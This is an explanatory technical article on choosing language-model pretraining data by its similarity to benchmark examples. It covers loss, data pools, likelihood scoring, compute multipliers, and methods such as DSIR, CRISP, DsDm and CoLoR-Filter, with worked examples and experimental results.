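# Selecting pretraining data by its similarity to benchmark examples

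## Choosing pretraining documents: pools, benchmarks and compute

A large language model acquires most of its general knowledge during pretraining, the first phase of training, on text that developers gather mainly from the web. The web has more text than most developers can train on, and much of it is spam, boilerplate or repetition, so developers have to select documents. A common method is to score every document with a rule called a scoring function and keep the documents with the highest scores. In targeted selection, the score depends on a target set, a small collection of texts that the chosen documents should match. Since 2023, several research groups have taken their target sets from benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with known answers that they also use to evaluate the finished models.

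The reasoning is that training on pages about school science should help a model answer school science questions. It is less obvious how much this helps, or how much the improvement matters, since a benchmark only samples a wider ability and a model can improve on the sample without improving much elsewhere.

### Next-token prediction

Before training, software cuts each text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At every position in a document the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really came next receives a higher probability. Cross-entropy loss measures how far the model still is from predicting well. For a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ it is

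L = −(1/n) Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

When the loss is calculated with base-2 logarithms, its unit is the bit. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 adds one bit to the total, a token at 1/4 adds two, and a token at 1/1,024 adds ten. If a model spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every token would add about 15.6 bits. Because different models split text into tokens differently, researchers often divide the total by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, which gives bits per byte.

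The training loss is an average over whatever text the developer supplies. A model trained on shop listings becomes good at predicting shop listings, and its loss may fall very low because listings are repetitive. A low training loss is therefore no sign of good data, and researchers comparing two datasets have to test the resulting models on something outside both.

### From crawl to pool

Most open pretraining collections start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. The archive holds around 250 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion each month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024).

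The archive holds each of those pages, such as a botany teacher's page about lichens, as HTML, with menus and scripts around the text, and an extraction program has to recover the prose. The choice of extractor affects how well the trained model performs. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on the output of three extractors, with the same filters applied after extraction. They averaged accuracy over 22 tasks on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained on Common Crawl's own extracted text scored 20.7, and those trained on text from two dedicated extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5.

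The lichen page then passes through coarse filters: a language filter and some hand-written rules against spam and junk text. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, which are very common on the web. The remaining documents form the data pool, a large and only lightly cleaned collection from which the training documents are selected.

DCLM-RefinedWeb is one of two pools that recur in experiments on targeted selection. It contains 24 trillion tokens, a tenth of the 240 trillion that Li and colleagues extracted from all Common Crawl data before 2023. Nobody deduplicated the whole pool at once, so many near-duplicates remain.

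The other pool, Nemotron-CC, is smaller and more heavily processed. Su, Kong and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA built it from 99 Common Crawl snapshots (*Nemotron-CC*, 2024). Its 6.3 trillion tokens consist of 4.4 trillion of original text, deduplicated across the whole collection, and 1.9 trillion of synthetic text that a language model wrote by rephrasing web pages. They found that the usual hand-written filtering rules removed 18.1% of the tokens that an automatic rater of educational value had marked as high-quality, so they exempted the better documents from those rules. About half a trillion of the synthetic tokens come from a prompt that asks for questions and answers about a page, some of them multiple-choice, so part of the pool resembles a benchmark even before any selection.

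Final selection keeps a percentage of the pool, commonly 10%. At that setting, 2.4 trillion tokens remain from DCLM-RefinedWeb, or 630 billion from Nemotron-CC.

### Benchmark questions and likelihood scoring

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is a typical benchmark. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, assembled 7,787 grade-school science questions that examiners had written for pupils. They tested two simple programs on the questions, one that retrieved matching sentences and one that counted how often words occur together. Questions that both programs got wrong went into the Challenge set, and the other 5,197 became ARC-Easy.

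Benchmark makers usually divide their questions into splits. For ARC-Easy, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "ai2_arc"* lists 2,251 questions for training, 570 for validation and 2,376 for testing. Developers may learn from the training split and tune their settings on the validation split, but should use the test split only to report a score. Careful work on targeted selection therefore takes its target set from the training questions. Web pages may still contain test questions, word for word or reworded, a problem researchers call contamination.

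*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, draws its worked examples from training splits. One of them is an ARC-Easy question: "Lichens are symbiotic organisms made of green algae and fungi ..." The options are carbon dioxide, food, protection and water, and the right answer is food.

An evaluator can give a model this question with the options labelled A to D and check whether the model assigns the highest probability to the letter B. Small models mostly fail at this format. The alternative is likelihood scoring, also known as the cloze format. The evaluator leaves the options out of the prompt, appends each in turn after the word "Answer:", and computes the probability P(a | q) of answer a given question q. The highest-scoring option counts as the model's choice. Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, got 24.0% of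 ARC-Easy questions right by letter, no better than guessing, and 63.4% by likelihood. Llama 3 8B did better by letter, with 92.4% against 86.6% by likelihood. An ARC-Easy score therefore means little without the scoring method, and scores from different papers are seldom comparable.

Long answers also tend to look improbable, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A common correction divides the log-probability by the number of characters. In an invented example where the correct answer is "food", suppose a model gives "food" a negative log-probability of 5 bits and "carbon dioxide" 14 bits. The model is right on the raw numbers, but per character "food" gets 1.25 bits and "carbon dioxide" only 1, so the correction makes it wrong. On ARC-Easy as a whole, however, the correction helps. Gu and colleagues found that it gave the best accuracy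 for 13 of the 15 models they tried. They also put the standard error for a model like Llama 2 7B at 1.2 percentage points on a sample of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions, so a selection method's one-point win on a single benchmark may be noise.

The negative log-probability of an answer, −log₂ P(a | q), is the cross-entropy loss summed over the answer's tokens. A benchmark therefore provides both an accuracy and a loss. The loss changes smoothly as a model improves, whereas accuracy changes only when one option becomes more probable than another. Several selection methods use this smoothness.

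### Training compute and the compute multiplier

Better data can show up as a higher score for the same expense or as the same score for less. The expense is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. For a model with N parameters and T training tokens it is approximately

C ≈ 6NT

A developer with a fixed C can buy a large model that trains on little text or a small one that trains on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best trade. One of their three approaches fits the final loss with the formula

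L(N, T) = E + c₁/N^α + c₂/T^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Compute-optimal training means choosing the N and T that minimise L with 6NT equal to C. All three approaches led to the conclusion that N and T should grow in about equal proportion. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that has become the rule of thumb.

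*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users therefore train a smaller model for far longer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

Most data selection experiments use modestly sized models and about 20 training tokens per parameter. A common setting is 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, which takes 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Results from even smaller runs may also be informative. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of curating data, scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 412 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion. However, the ten methods did not include every kind of targeted selection, and even when scores correlate across methods, any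 one method could do better or worse relative to the others as models get larger.

The compute multiplier measures how much compute better data saves. If method A has a multiplier of X over method B, A needs only 1/X of the compute to reach the same score, with both at their compute-optimal settings. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Apple, 2025) reports a multiplier of 1.8 for BETR, which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, over DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filter for general quality. BETR therefore needs about 55% of the compute. In the common setting above, that would reduce 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs to about 3.2 × 10²¹. Under the 20-to-1 rule, both model size and token count would shrink, so a model of roughly 5.1 billion parameters trained on 103 billion tokens would match one of 6.9 billion trained on 138 billion.

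A multiplier depends on the score used and the method chosen for comparison. A weak comparison inflates it. For example, the same BETR data has a multiplier of 4.7 over the unfiltered pool. The multiplier also covers only training and excludes the compute needed to score billions of documents.

### The selection problem

Let D be the pool, B the target set, and K the number of tokens to keep. Ideally, a developer would find the subset S of D, with at most K tokens, for which a model trained on S scores highest on B. Nobody can do this directly, because a pool of n documents has 2ⁿ subsets and properly testing even one takes a full training run.

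Practical methods replace the search with a score s(d) for each document d. Albalak and colleagues split every such method into a utility function, which assigns the score, and a selection mechanism, which uses the scores to choose documents. The simplest mechanism sorts the pool by s(d) and takes documents from the top until they add up to K tokens. Another samples documents at random, with higher-scoring documents more likely to be chosen. Either way, the method scores each document on its own. Two nearly identical lichen pages therefore receive nearly identical scores, even though the model learns little from the second that it didn't learn from the first. This is one reason deduplication earlier in the pipeline is so important.

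The choice of budget also depends on the length of training. Recent open-weight models train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, according to *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026). A developer who kept the top tenth of Nemotron-CC, 630 billion tokens, and trained for 15 trillion tokens would go through each document about 24 times. According to earlier work that Su and colleagues cite, the returns from repetition diminish after about four passes. A very selective filter that performs well in a short experiment may therefore leave too little text for a long training run.

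The selection then depends on how s(d) is computed. One option is to use the document's similarity to B. The teacher's page shares words such as "algae", "fungi" and "symbiotic" with the ARC-Easy question, and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, would place the two close together even if the page used different words. Similarity takes little compute, but it is only a proxy for usefulness. A page that lists fifty lichen quiz questions without answers would be very similar to the target and might teach the model nothing about which organism feeds the other.

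A more direct approach predicts the effect of a document on the model's loss over B. Write L_B(θ) for the loss that a model with parameters θ incurs on the answers in the target set, and θ_d for its parameters after a training step on document d. The score is then

s(d) = L_B(θ) − L_B(θ_d)

A page scores well if training on it makes "food" more probable after the lichen question, whatever words the page contains. This score is closer to what the developer wants, but it takes far more compute to calculate, so every method of this type approximates it. The effect of a single training step on a half-trained or much smaller model may not match the effect over a whole run.

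The remaining option drops B and scores documents by a general definition of quality. Su and colleagues, for instance, had language models grade web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value and trained fast classifiers to imitate the grades. A clear article on mortgages could then outrank a muddled one on lichens. Benchmarks still influence which documents are selected, because developers commonly choose among definitions of quality by looking at benchmark results.

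The methods above score each document separately, but some developers work with groups of documents instead. Held describes the pipeline used by Marin, an open project to train language models. In 2026, the pipeline started with 18.71 billion documents containing 25.25 trillion tokens. The team removed duplicates and benchmark answers, then sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups using 40 topics and five quality bands. It then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the groups and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the mixture.

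With only 200 weights to set, a developer can measure how changing them affects trained models. Doing this for billions of individual documents is infeasible, so document-level methods rely on similarity, approximate effects or quality grades instead. Grouping is coarser, though, because every document in a group gets the same weight. A clear explanation of symbiosis is treated the same as a careless one that shares its topic and quality band.

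## Matching word statistics: importance resampling (DSIR) and its relatives

The simplest way to measure similarity to a target set is to compare word counts. Researchers selected training data this way long before anyone used a benchmark as the target. At the time, language models were tables of word counts that speech recognition and machine translation systems used to choose between candidate sentences.

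### Cross-entropy difference

Suppose a developer wants a model of parliamentary speech and has ten years of transcripts plus a much larger archive of news. The developer could train a small model on the transcripts and keep the news sentences it predicts best, meaning those with the lowest cross-entropy loss. However, some sentences score well whatever the target, because strings of common words such as "he said that it was" are easy for any model to predict.

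Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, removed this advantage with a second model, trained on a random sample of the archive. They scored each sentence s by

H_target(s) − H_pool(s)

where both terms are losses per word, and kept the sentences with the lowest scores. "He said that it was" has a low loss under both models, so its score is close to zero. "The committee adopted the amendment" has a much lower loss under the parliamentary model, which makes its score negative.

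The subtraction follows from Bayes' rule if we assume that the archive contains a hidden subset of sentences from the same source as the transcripts. The probability that s belongs to this subset is then proportional to P(s | target) / P(s | pool). Taking the negative logarithm of this ratio and dividing by the number of words gives the score above. The newer methods in this section estimate the same ratio in other ways.

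Moore and Lewis used 48 million tokens of European Parliament proceedings as the target and 3.4 billion tokens of news as the pool. They trained models on the selected sentences and measured perplexity (2 to the power of the loss in bits) on 2,000 later sentences from the Parliament. A model trained on the whole pool had a perplexity of 135. Selecting sentences by the target model's score alone lowered this to 124 using 36% of the pool, and selecting by the difference score lowered it to 101 using less than 7%.

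Dividing by length was essential. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the undivided log ratio had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length, compared with 0.04 for the version that used losses per word. Most news sentences look a little unlike parliamentary speech, and each extra word adds evidence against them, so the undivided ratio ranks short sentences above long ones whatever they are about. Selecting by the undivided ratio was not significantly better than selecting at random.

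The method became standard in machine translation, and Axelrod was still trying to improve it seven years later in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017). The targets were domains such as parliamentary speech. In *NLP From Scratch Without Large-Scale Pretraining* (2021), Yao, Zheng and colleagues used benchmark examples instead. They treated each training example from eight text classification datasets as a search query and retrieved similar texts from a general corpus with BM25, a keyword-matching formula from search engines. Models trained from scratch on the retrieved text and the labelled examples slightly outperformed RoBERTa-Large, a widely used language model from 2019, with about a hundredth of the training compute. However, each dataset needed its own model, so the approach was less general.

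### How DSIR works

Searching with one example at a time also tends to return the same documents repeatedly. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar et al., 2023) reports that only 1.8 million of the 6.1 million documents retrieved this way were distinct. The paper's method, DSIR, compares each document with the target set as a whole and aims to select documents whose combined word frequencies match those of the target.

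The program first lowercases a document and lists every word and every pair of adjacent words. "Algae make food" yields five items: "algae", "make", "food", "algae make" and "make food". A hash function, which maps any string to a fixed but arbitrary number, assigns each item to one of 10,000 buckets. The document becomes a vector z of 10,000 counts, one per bucket. Word pairs far outnumber buckets, so unrelated items often share a bucket. This adds some noise but keeps the vectors short.

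Next, the program counts buckets across a sample of the pool and across the target set, and divides by the totals. The result is two probability distributions, p for the pool and q for the target. DSIR then treats a document as a bag of independent draws from one distribution or the other. The importance weight of the document is the ratio of its probabilities:

w(z) = q(z) / p(z) = Πⱼ (qⱼ / pⱼ)^zⱼ

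ln w(z) = Σⱼ zⱼ ln(qⱼ / pⱼ)

Finally, DSIR draws the required number of documents at random without replacement, with chances proportional to their weights. In practice, it adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each log weight and keeps the documents with the highest totals, which is mathematically equivalent and much faster.

Xie and colleagues explain the random draw with coin flips. Suppose a pool of flips is 90% heads and 10% tails, and the target is a fair coin. Each tail then has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each head has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Selecting the ten flips with the highest weights gives ten tails, which is no closer to a fair coin than the pool was. Drawing flips in proportion to their weights gives about half of each, provided the pool is large enough. In simulations, the share of heads was 44% with a pool of 100 flips and 50% with a pool of 500.

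### A worked example, and the problem of length

With three buckets instead of 10,000, the calculation fits on a line. Let the pool probabilities be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the target probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The third bucket might hold "symbiotic", rare on the web and common in the target questions. A document with counts (1, 1, 3) has the log weight

1 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 1 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 3 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −1.10 + 0 + 4.83 = 3.73

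Its weight is e^3.73, or about 42. A document with counts (3, 1, 1), made mostly of words that are common in the pool, has a log weight of −1.69 and a weight of 0.19. The first document is therefore about 225 times as likely to be picked in a single draw.

Pasting a second copy of the first document below the original changes the counts to (2, 2, 6), doubles the log weight to 7.46 and raises the weight to about 1,740. The longer version is 42 times as likely to be drawn as the original, although a model could learn nothing new from it. Doubling the off-target document lowers its log weight to −3.37. Length thus magnifies a document's log weight, whether positive or negative. Dividing by the number of items, as Moore and Lewis did, would give both versions of the first document the same score of 0.75.

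DSIR does not correct its scores for document length. Xie and colleagues largely avoided the resulting bias because they cut their pool into 128-word chunks before scoring. Whole web pages vary far more in length. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) reran DSIR with benchmark targets in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* and traced much of its shortfall to length bias in the scores.

### The 2023 experiments

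The pool was the Pile, an 800-gigabyte open collection of web pages, academic papers, books and code, which came to about 1.7 billion chunks. Xie and colleagues ran two experiments on it, with different kinds of target. Both used models that fill in masked words and need fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) before they can perform a task. Generative models have since replaced this type for general use, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

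The first experiment used eight classification benchmarks as targets, two each from computer science papers, biomedicine, news and product or film reviews. The unlabelled training inputs of each benchmark formed a target set, for which DSIR selected 25 million chunks. The team continued the pretraining of RoBERTa-base on these chunks, fine-tuned the result on the same benchmark and measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Average F1 was 82.2 with no extra pretraining, 82.6 with randomly chosen text, 83.5 with text that experts had chosen by hand for each field and 83.8 with DSIR.

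About four-fifths of the 1.2-point gain over random text came from two datasets, ACL-ARC (the role of citations in computational linguistics papers) and ChemProt (interactions between chemicals and proteins). Their specialised vocabulary is rare in a general pool, so one would expect word matching to help most on them. The difference was at most 0.1 points on film reviews and general news. A simpler method, which trained a fastText classifier to recognise the target and kept the highest-scoring text, reached 83.7, so DSIR's statistical method added very little here.

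When text was selected for one field and the model was fine-tuned on a dataset from another, the average F1 was 81.2, lower than with no extra pretraining. Text selected for computer science papers transferred best to other fields, and text selected for reviews transferred worst.

In the second experiment, the team used Wikipedia and books as the target instead of a benchmark, treating them as examples of good prose, as GPT-3's developers had. They trained BERT-base models from scratch on 26 billion tokens and evaluated them on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

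| Selection method | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Random | 80.25 |
| Classifier with a noisy threshold, as for GPT-3 | 79.85 |
| Classifier, top scorers only | 81.47 |
| DSIR, top weights only | 81.38 |
| DSIR with resampling | 82.30 |

DSIR gained 2 points over random selection and 2.5 over the GPT-3 method. About three-quarters of the gain over random selection came from two of the eight tasks, and on one of those two, scores varied by 2 to 3 points between fine-tuning runs. The 0.9-point difference between the two versions of DSIR supports the argument from coin flips, because the version without resampling is close to the older method of taking the examples with the best cross-entropy differences. For a broad target, matching the overall mix seems to work better than collecting the most typical examples.

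These gains show only that text resembling Wikipedia and books was good general training data for a small BERT model, though people often cite them as evidence for selecting data with benchmarks. The evidence on benchmark targets comes from the first experiment, where the average gain was about half as large.

Xie and colleagues also looked for a way to judge a selection without training a model on it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σⱼ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ), measures how far one distribution is from another. In the three-bucket example, the divergence between target and pool is 0.59. A selection with bucket frequencies of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) would lower it to 0.12, a "KL reduction" of 0.47. Across eight selection methods in the first experiment, KL reduction had a correlation of 0.82 with average F1. The relationship held even for hand-picked text, which was chosen without using n-grams. With only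 eight points, however, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.97.

DSIR selected 100 million documents from the full Pile in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores, and spent nearly all of that time computing weights. Because it needs so little compute, DSIR became a common baseline for later work, although it sometimes failed to beat random selection on generative models.

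### Other features

Word pairs don't capture meaning, so an obvious change is to calculate the weights from embeddings. Xie and colleagues tried this and scored 81.4 on GLUE, against 82.3 with n-grams. They considered the attempt preliminary because it is difficult to estimate smooth probability distributions over hundreds of dimensions. Gu, Chen and Li repeated the comparison on a smaller scale in *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025), and n-grams scored higher on five of six GLUE tasks. But because they lacked compute, they replaced only 47,000 of the 1.7 million texts that DSIR had selected. The two training sets were 97% identical, so differences between the models are weak evidence about the features.

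In *Target-Aware Language Modeling via Granular Data Sampling*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2024) kept DSIR's counting method but changed the units it counts. They adapted the Llama 3 tokenizer's vocabulary to the target so that it contained word fragments, whole words and multi-word phrases. Using the validation questions of eight benchmarks as the target, they selected 1% of a web dataset and trained generative models on it. At 125 million parameters, average accuracy was 45.6% with random text, 46.3% with ordinary n-grams and 47.6% with these mixed units. The advantage over ordinary n-grams shrank to 0.3 points or less in the three larger models, of up to 1.5 billion parameters. An appendix compares vocabularies, but some of its per-task scores are identical to those reported elsewhere for the random and n-gram models under different names, so the comparison can't be used to determine which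 part of the change mattered.

### Weighting clusters instead of words: CRISP

CRISP, short for clustered importance sampling, applies the same ratio to groups of texts with similar meaning. Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2025) developed it at Apple and described it in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*. They selected data from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web collection of more than 30 trillion tokens. They split the collection into windows of 1,024 tokens and grouped the windows by their embeddings into about 260,000 clusters. One cluster might hold pages about fungi and lichens, and another pages about mortgage rates.

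The program then finds the nearest cluster for each target example and counts. The weight of a cluster c is

w(c) = P(c | target) / P(c | pool)

If 0.5% of the target examples but only 0.002% of the pool fall in the lichen cluster, the cluster has a weight of 250. During training, the program repeatedly picks a cluster with probability equal to its share of the target, then picks a random window from that cluster. Each window belongs to one cluster, so its weight is a single ratio, whereas a DSIR weight is a product of hundreds of ratios and can become extreme because of length and small errors in p and q.

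CRISP assumes that web text and target text in the same cluster are interchangeable for training. This is less plausible with only 64 clusters, because each one covers a huge range of topics. The assumption is safer with 16.7 million clusters, but a thousand or so target questions fall into only a tiny fraction of them, and the counts depend on which questions happen to be in the set. On ARC-Easy, accuracy was 65.2% with 64 clusters, 71.2% with 260,000 and 62.3% with 16.7 million.

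For their main experiments, Grangier and colleagues randomly split each evaluation set in half, using one half as the target and testing on the other. They avoided the official training splits because the one for MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, contains ARC questions. The models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 120 billion tokens. Besides CRISP, the team tried a classifier on embeddings, a gradient-based method called DoGE, and a modern form of cross-entropy difference that uses two neural language models.

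| Accuracy (%) | No selection | Cross-entropy difference | DoGE | Classifier | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 58.4 | 58.9 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 71.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.4 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 38.6 |
| MMLU | 30.0 | 31.1 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 33.4 |

Cross-entropy difference did worst of the four on ARC, even though it used the most compute of the text-scoring methods, running two neural models over the whole pool. CRISP's lead over DoGE may come from finer clusters rather than a better rule, since the two were about equal at 64 clusters and DoGE required too much compute to run with more.

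On both parts of ARC, a CRISP model with 1.3 billion parameters beat a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on unselected text. CRISP reached the same accuracy with about 1/30 of the GPU hours on ARC and 1/7 on MMLU. This comparison favors CRISP because the baseline is lightly filtered web text rather than text chosen by a good general-purpose filter. It also leaves out the 5,400 GPU hours needed to embed the pool, although a developer can reuse the embeddings for any target. The gain on ARC-Easy shrank with scale, from 15.8 points at 350 million parameters to 4.6 at 6.7 billion, while the gain on MMLU rose slightly, from 2.8 to 3.6.

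A narrow target needs a very large pool. With all of RedPajama-v2 as the pool, the MMLU model trained on each window 1.04 times on average. With a pool of 120 billion tokens, the average rose to 22 and the benefit disappeared partway through training. A model that trained on ordinary web text for 90% of the run and on CRISP data for the rest scored 32.9% on MMLU, close to the 33.4% of a full CRISP run.

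The improvement came with losses in other abilities. When the target was a set of biomedical papers, the CRISP model predicted 97% of unseen biomedical documents better than the baseline model did, but only 6% of general web documents. On benchmarks, the losses depended on how broad the target was. Selecting for MMLU, which covers many subjects, improved scores on all four benchmarks in the study at 1.3 billion parameters. Selecting for ARC lowered the MMLU score by about a point. Selecting for the reasoning part of RewardBench, which asks a model to tell correct from incorrect solutions to maths and programming problems, lowered the ARC-Easy score from 58.4% to 42.4%. A model trained on an equal mixture of the three targets beat the baseline on every benchmark, scoring 68.6% on ARC-Easy and 31.1% on MMLU.

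## Predicting the effect on the trained model: DsDm, CoLoR-Filter and OPUS

DSIR and CRISP select text that resembles the target, on the assumption that similar text is useful. Several research groups have dropped this assumption and score a document by its predicted effect on the model's loss on the target. Even approximating this effect can take more compute than the better data saves.

### DsDm: a coefficient for every document

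Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, treat selection as an optimization problem. Let L(x, S) be the expected loss on a target example x after training a model on the subset S. Given n target examples, the best subset of k documents is

S* = argmin (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, S), over all S with |S| = k

Their method, DsDm, replaces L(x, S) with a datamodel, a simple function that predicts the loss from the list of documents in S. The datamodel is linear:

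L(x, S) ≈ Σ θₓ(d), summed over the documents d in S

The coefficient θₓ(d) is the amount by which document d changes the predicted loss on x. It is negative for a helpful document and positive for a harmful one. Averaging over the target examples gives one coefficient per document, and the predicted loss on the whole target set is the sum of these averages over the documents in S. Each document adds the same amount whatever else S contains, so the k documents with the smallest averages form the subset with the lowest predicted loss. They can be found by sorting the documents instead of searching over all possible subsets.

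Suppose there are two target questions about lichens, and the coefficients are −0.04 and −0.02 for a botany teacher's page, +0.01 and −0.01 for a page about mortgages, and +0.02 and 0 for a lichen quiz without answers. The averages are −0.03, 0 and +0.01. If DsDm could keep only two documents, it would choose the botany and mortgage pages and drop the quiz, although the quiz looks most like the target.

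A direct way to estimate the coefficients is to train models on many random subsets, record each model's loss on x, and regress the losses on which documents each subset contained. This takes thousands of models. Engstrom and colleagues used TRAK, an estimator that needs less compute, and trained only four models, each with 125 million parameters. For every document, they computed a gradient, a list of numbers describing how the model's predictions on that document respond to small changes in each parameter. They used a random projection to compress each gradient from 125 million numbers to 16,384 while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients.

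TRAK then treats the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are these gradients. For linear models, statisticians have a formula that estimates how removing one training example changes a prediction. For a single network, the estimated benefit of document d for target example x is

φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(d) · (1 − p_d)

Here φ is a compressed gradient, Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all the documents, and p_d is the average probability the network assigns to the correct next token in d. The product is large when training on d and training on x would move the parameters in the same direction. The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions that many documents share, and the last factor gives less weight to documents the network already predicts well. Documents with a greater benefit have smaller coefficients.

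### Targeted tests, held-out tests and cost

Engstrom and colleagues split C4, a cleaned web crawl, into 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens and selected training data from it for four target tasks. These were SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), Jeopardy (trivia), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage from a book) and CS-Algorithms (problems such as checking whether parentheses balance). They divided each task's examples into a target set and a separate test set, then trained 125-million-parameter models on the selected text. The main text gives the training length as 6 billion tokens and the appendix gives it as 26 billion, but only the longer figure fits the paper's compute comparison.

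DsDm measured the log-probability of the right answer, because models this small answer very few questions correctly. It was best or tied for best on all four tasks, and its models matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on randomly selected text with ten times the compute. DSIR and a fastText-based classifier, both aimed at the same target sets, did not reliably beat random selection on SQuAD and CS-Algorithms. They matched DsDm only on LAMBADA.

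DsDm's selections were often surprising. For SQuAD, DSIR and the classifier chose text about history and politics that resembled Wikipedia, while DsDm's top choices included an advertisement for leather sofas that contained a question. For Jeopardy and CS-Algorithms, its top choices included apparent nonsense. The documents it ranked lowest for SQuAD often contained questions and answers, yet models trained on them did much worse than models trained on random text. The ranking therefore reflected a real difference between documents that a human reader would miss.

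To test wider ability, DsDm targeted SQuAD, Jeopardy and LAMBADA jointly and evaluated on 15 other benchmarks. It reused the scores from the 125-million-parameter models to select data for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At the largest size, average accuracy was 36.3% with random text and 38.3% with DsDm. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random text with twice the compute also scored 38.3%, so DsDm had a compute multiplier of about 2 over random selection.

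All of the net gain came from six benchmarks of reading comprehension and world knowledge, the abilities that SQuAD and Jeopardy test. Accuracy on the other nine fell by 0.2 points on average. In a separate experiment, 760-million-parameter models trained on data selected for LAMBADA alone scored lower on world knowledge than those trained on random text. The benefit thus extended to unseen benchmarks, but mainly to ones similar to the targets.

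Engstrom and colleagues count 1.2 billion forward and backward passes for selection, each over one 1,024-token piece. By the 6NT rule, this comes to about 9.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, more than four times the 2.0 × 10²⁰ used to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They argue that the overhead is small for models of practical size and that a developer can store the gradients and reuse them for new targets. The same selection would add only 16% to a training run of 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, but larger runs also need larger pools. Computing gradients over the 24 trillion tokens of DCLM-RefinedWeb with four models of the size used for selection would take about 7.2 × 10²² FLOPs, 13 times as much as that run.

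### How strong is the case against similarity?

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that similarity to the target isn't enough to identify useful data. In the held-out test, DSIR and the classifier targeted a mix of Wikipedia, books and other well-regarded web text, whereas DsDm targeted three tasks. This difference doesn't explain their failure, because neither method beat random selection even when given the same three tasks as DsDm. Length bias, which hurts DSIR on whole web pages, can't explain it either, because every piece of text had the same length.

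Still, both methods compare only words and short phrases. A SQuAD example combines a passage, a question and an answer drawn from the passage, and word counts capture the topic but not this structure. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that n-grams may miss how instructions define a task. They did not test any method that uses embeddings to measure similarity to the target. CRISP, which does this through clusters, later raised ARC-Easy accuracy by 12.8 points. The experiments are therefore evidence against matching words, not against using similarity in general.

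The evidence against matching words is mixed. In *CoLoR-Filter*, Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues also selected text from C4 for small models, with the training questions of eight multiple-choice benchmarks as the target. Models trained on text chosen by DSIR averaged 48.3% accuracy, compared with 46.3% for random text and 47.1% for eight times as much random text. The models were about the same size as those in the DsDm tests, so the disagreement is more likely due to the target tasks. A multiple-choice science question followed by its answer reads much like an ordinary sentence about science, but few web pages contain anything like a string of brackets to be balanced.

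DsDm's choices may also suit small models better than large ones. A model with 125 million parameters may benefit most from text that teaches it the form of an answer, which a larger model would learn anyway. The gains at 1.3 billion parameters show that some of the benefit carries over, but none of these experiments tested a model with 7 billion parameters or more.

### CoLoR-Filter: the difference between two losses

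CoLoR-Filter, short for conditional loss reduction filtering, avoids computing a gradient for every document. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule. They look for the subset S that makes the target set B most probable, which is the same as minimising

−log P(B | S) = −log P(S | B) + log P(S) − log P(B)

The last term doesn't depend on S, so it drops out. The other two ask how probable the selected text is, with and without knowledge of the target. To estimate them, the team trained one model on a random sample of the pool and then fine-tuned a copy of it on the target examples. If each document is treated separately, the sum splits into one score per document:

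score(d) = loss of the fine-tuned model on d − loss of the original model on d

The filter keeps the documents with the lowest scores. If fine-tuning on science questions makes a page about lichens easier to predict, the page gets a lower score.

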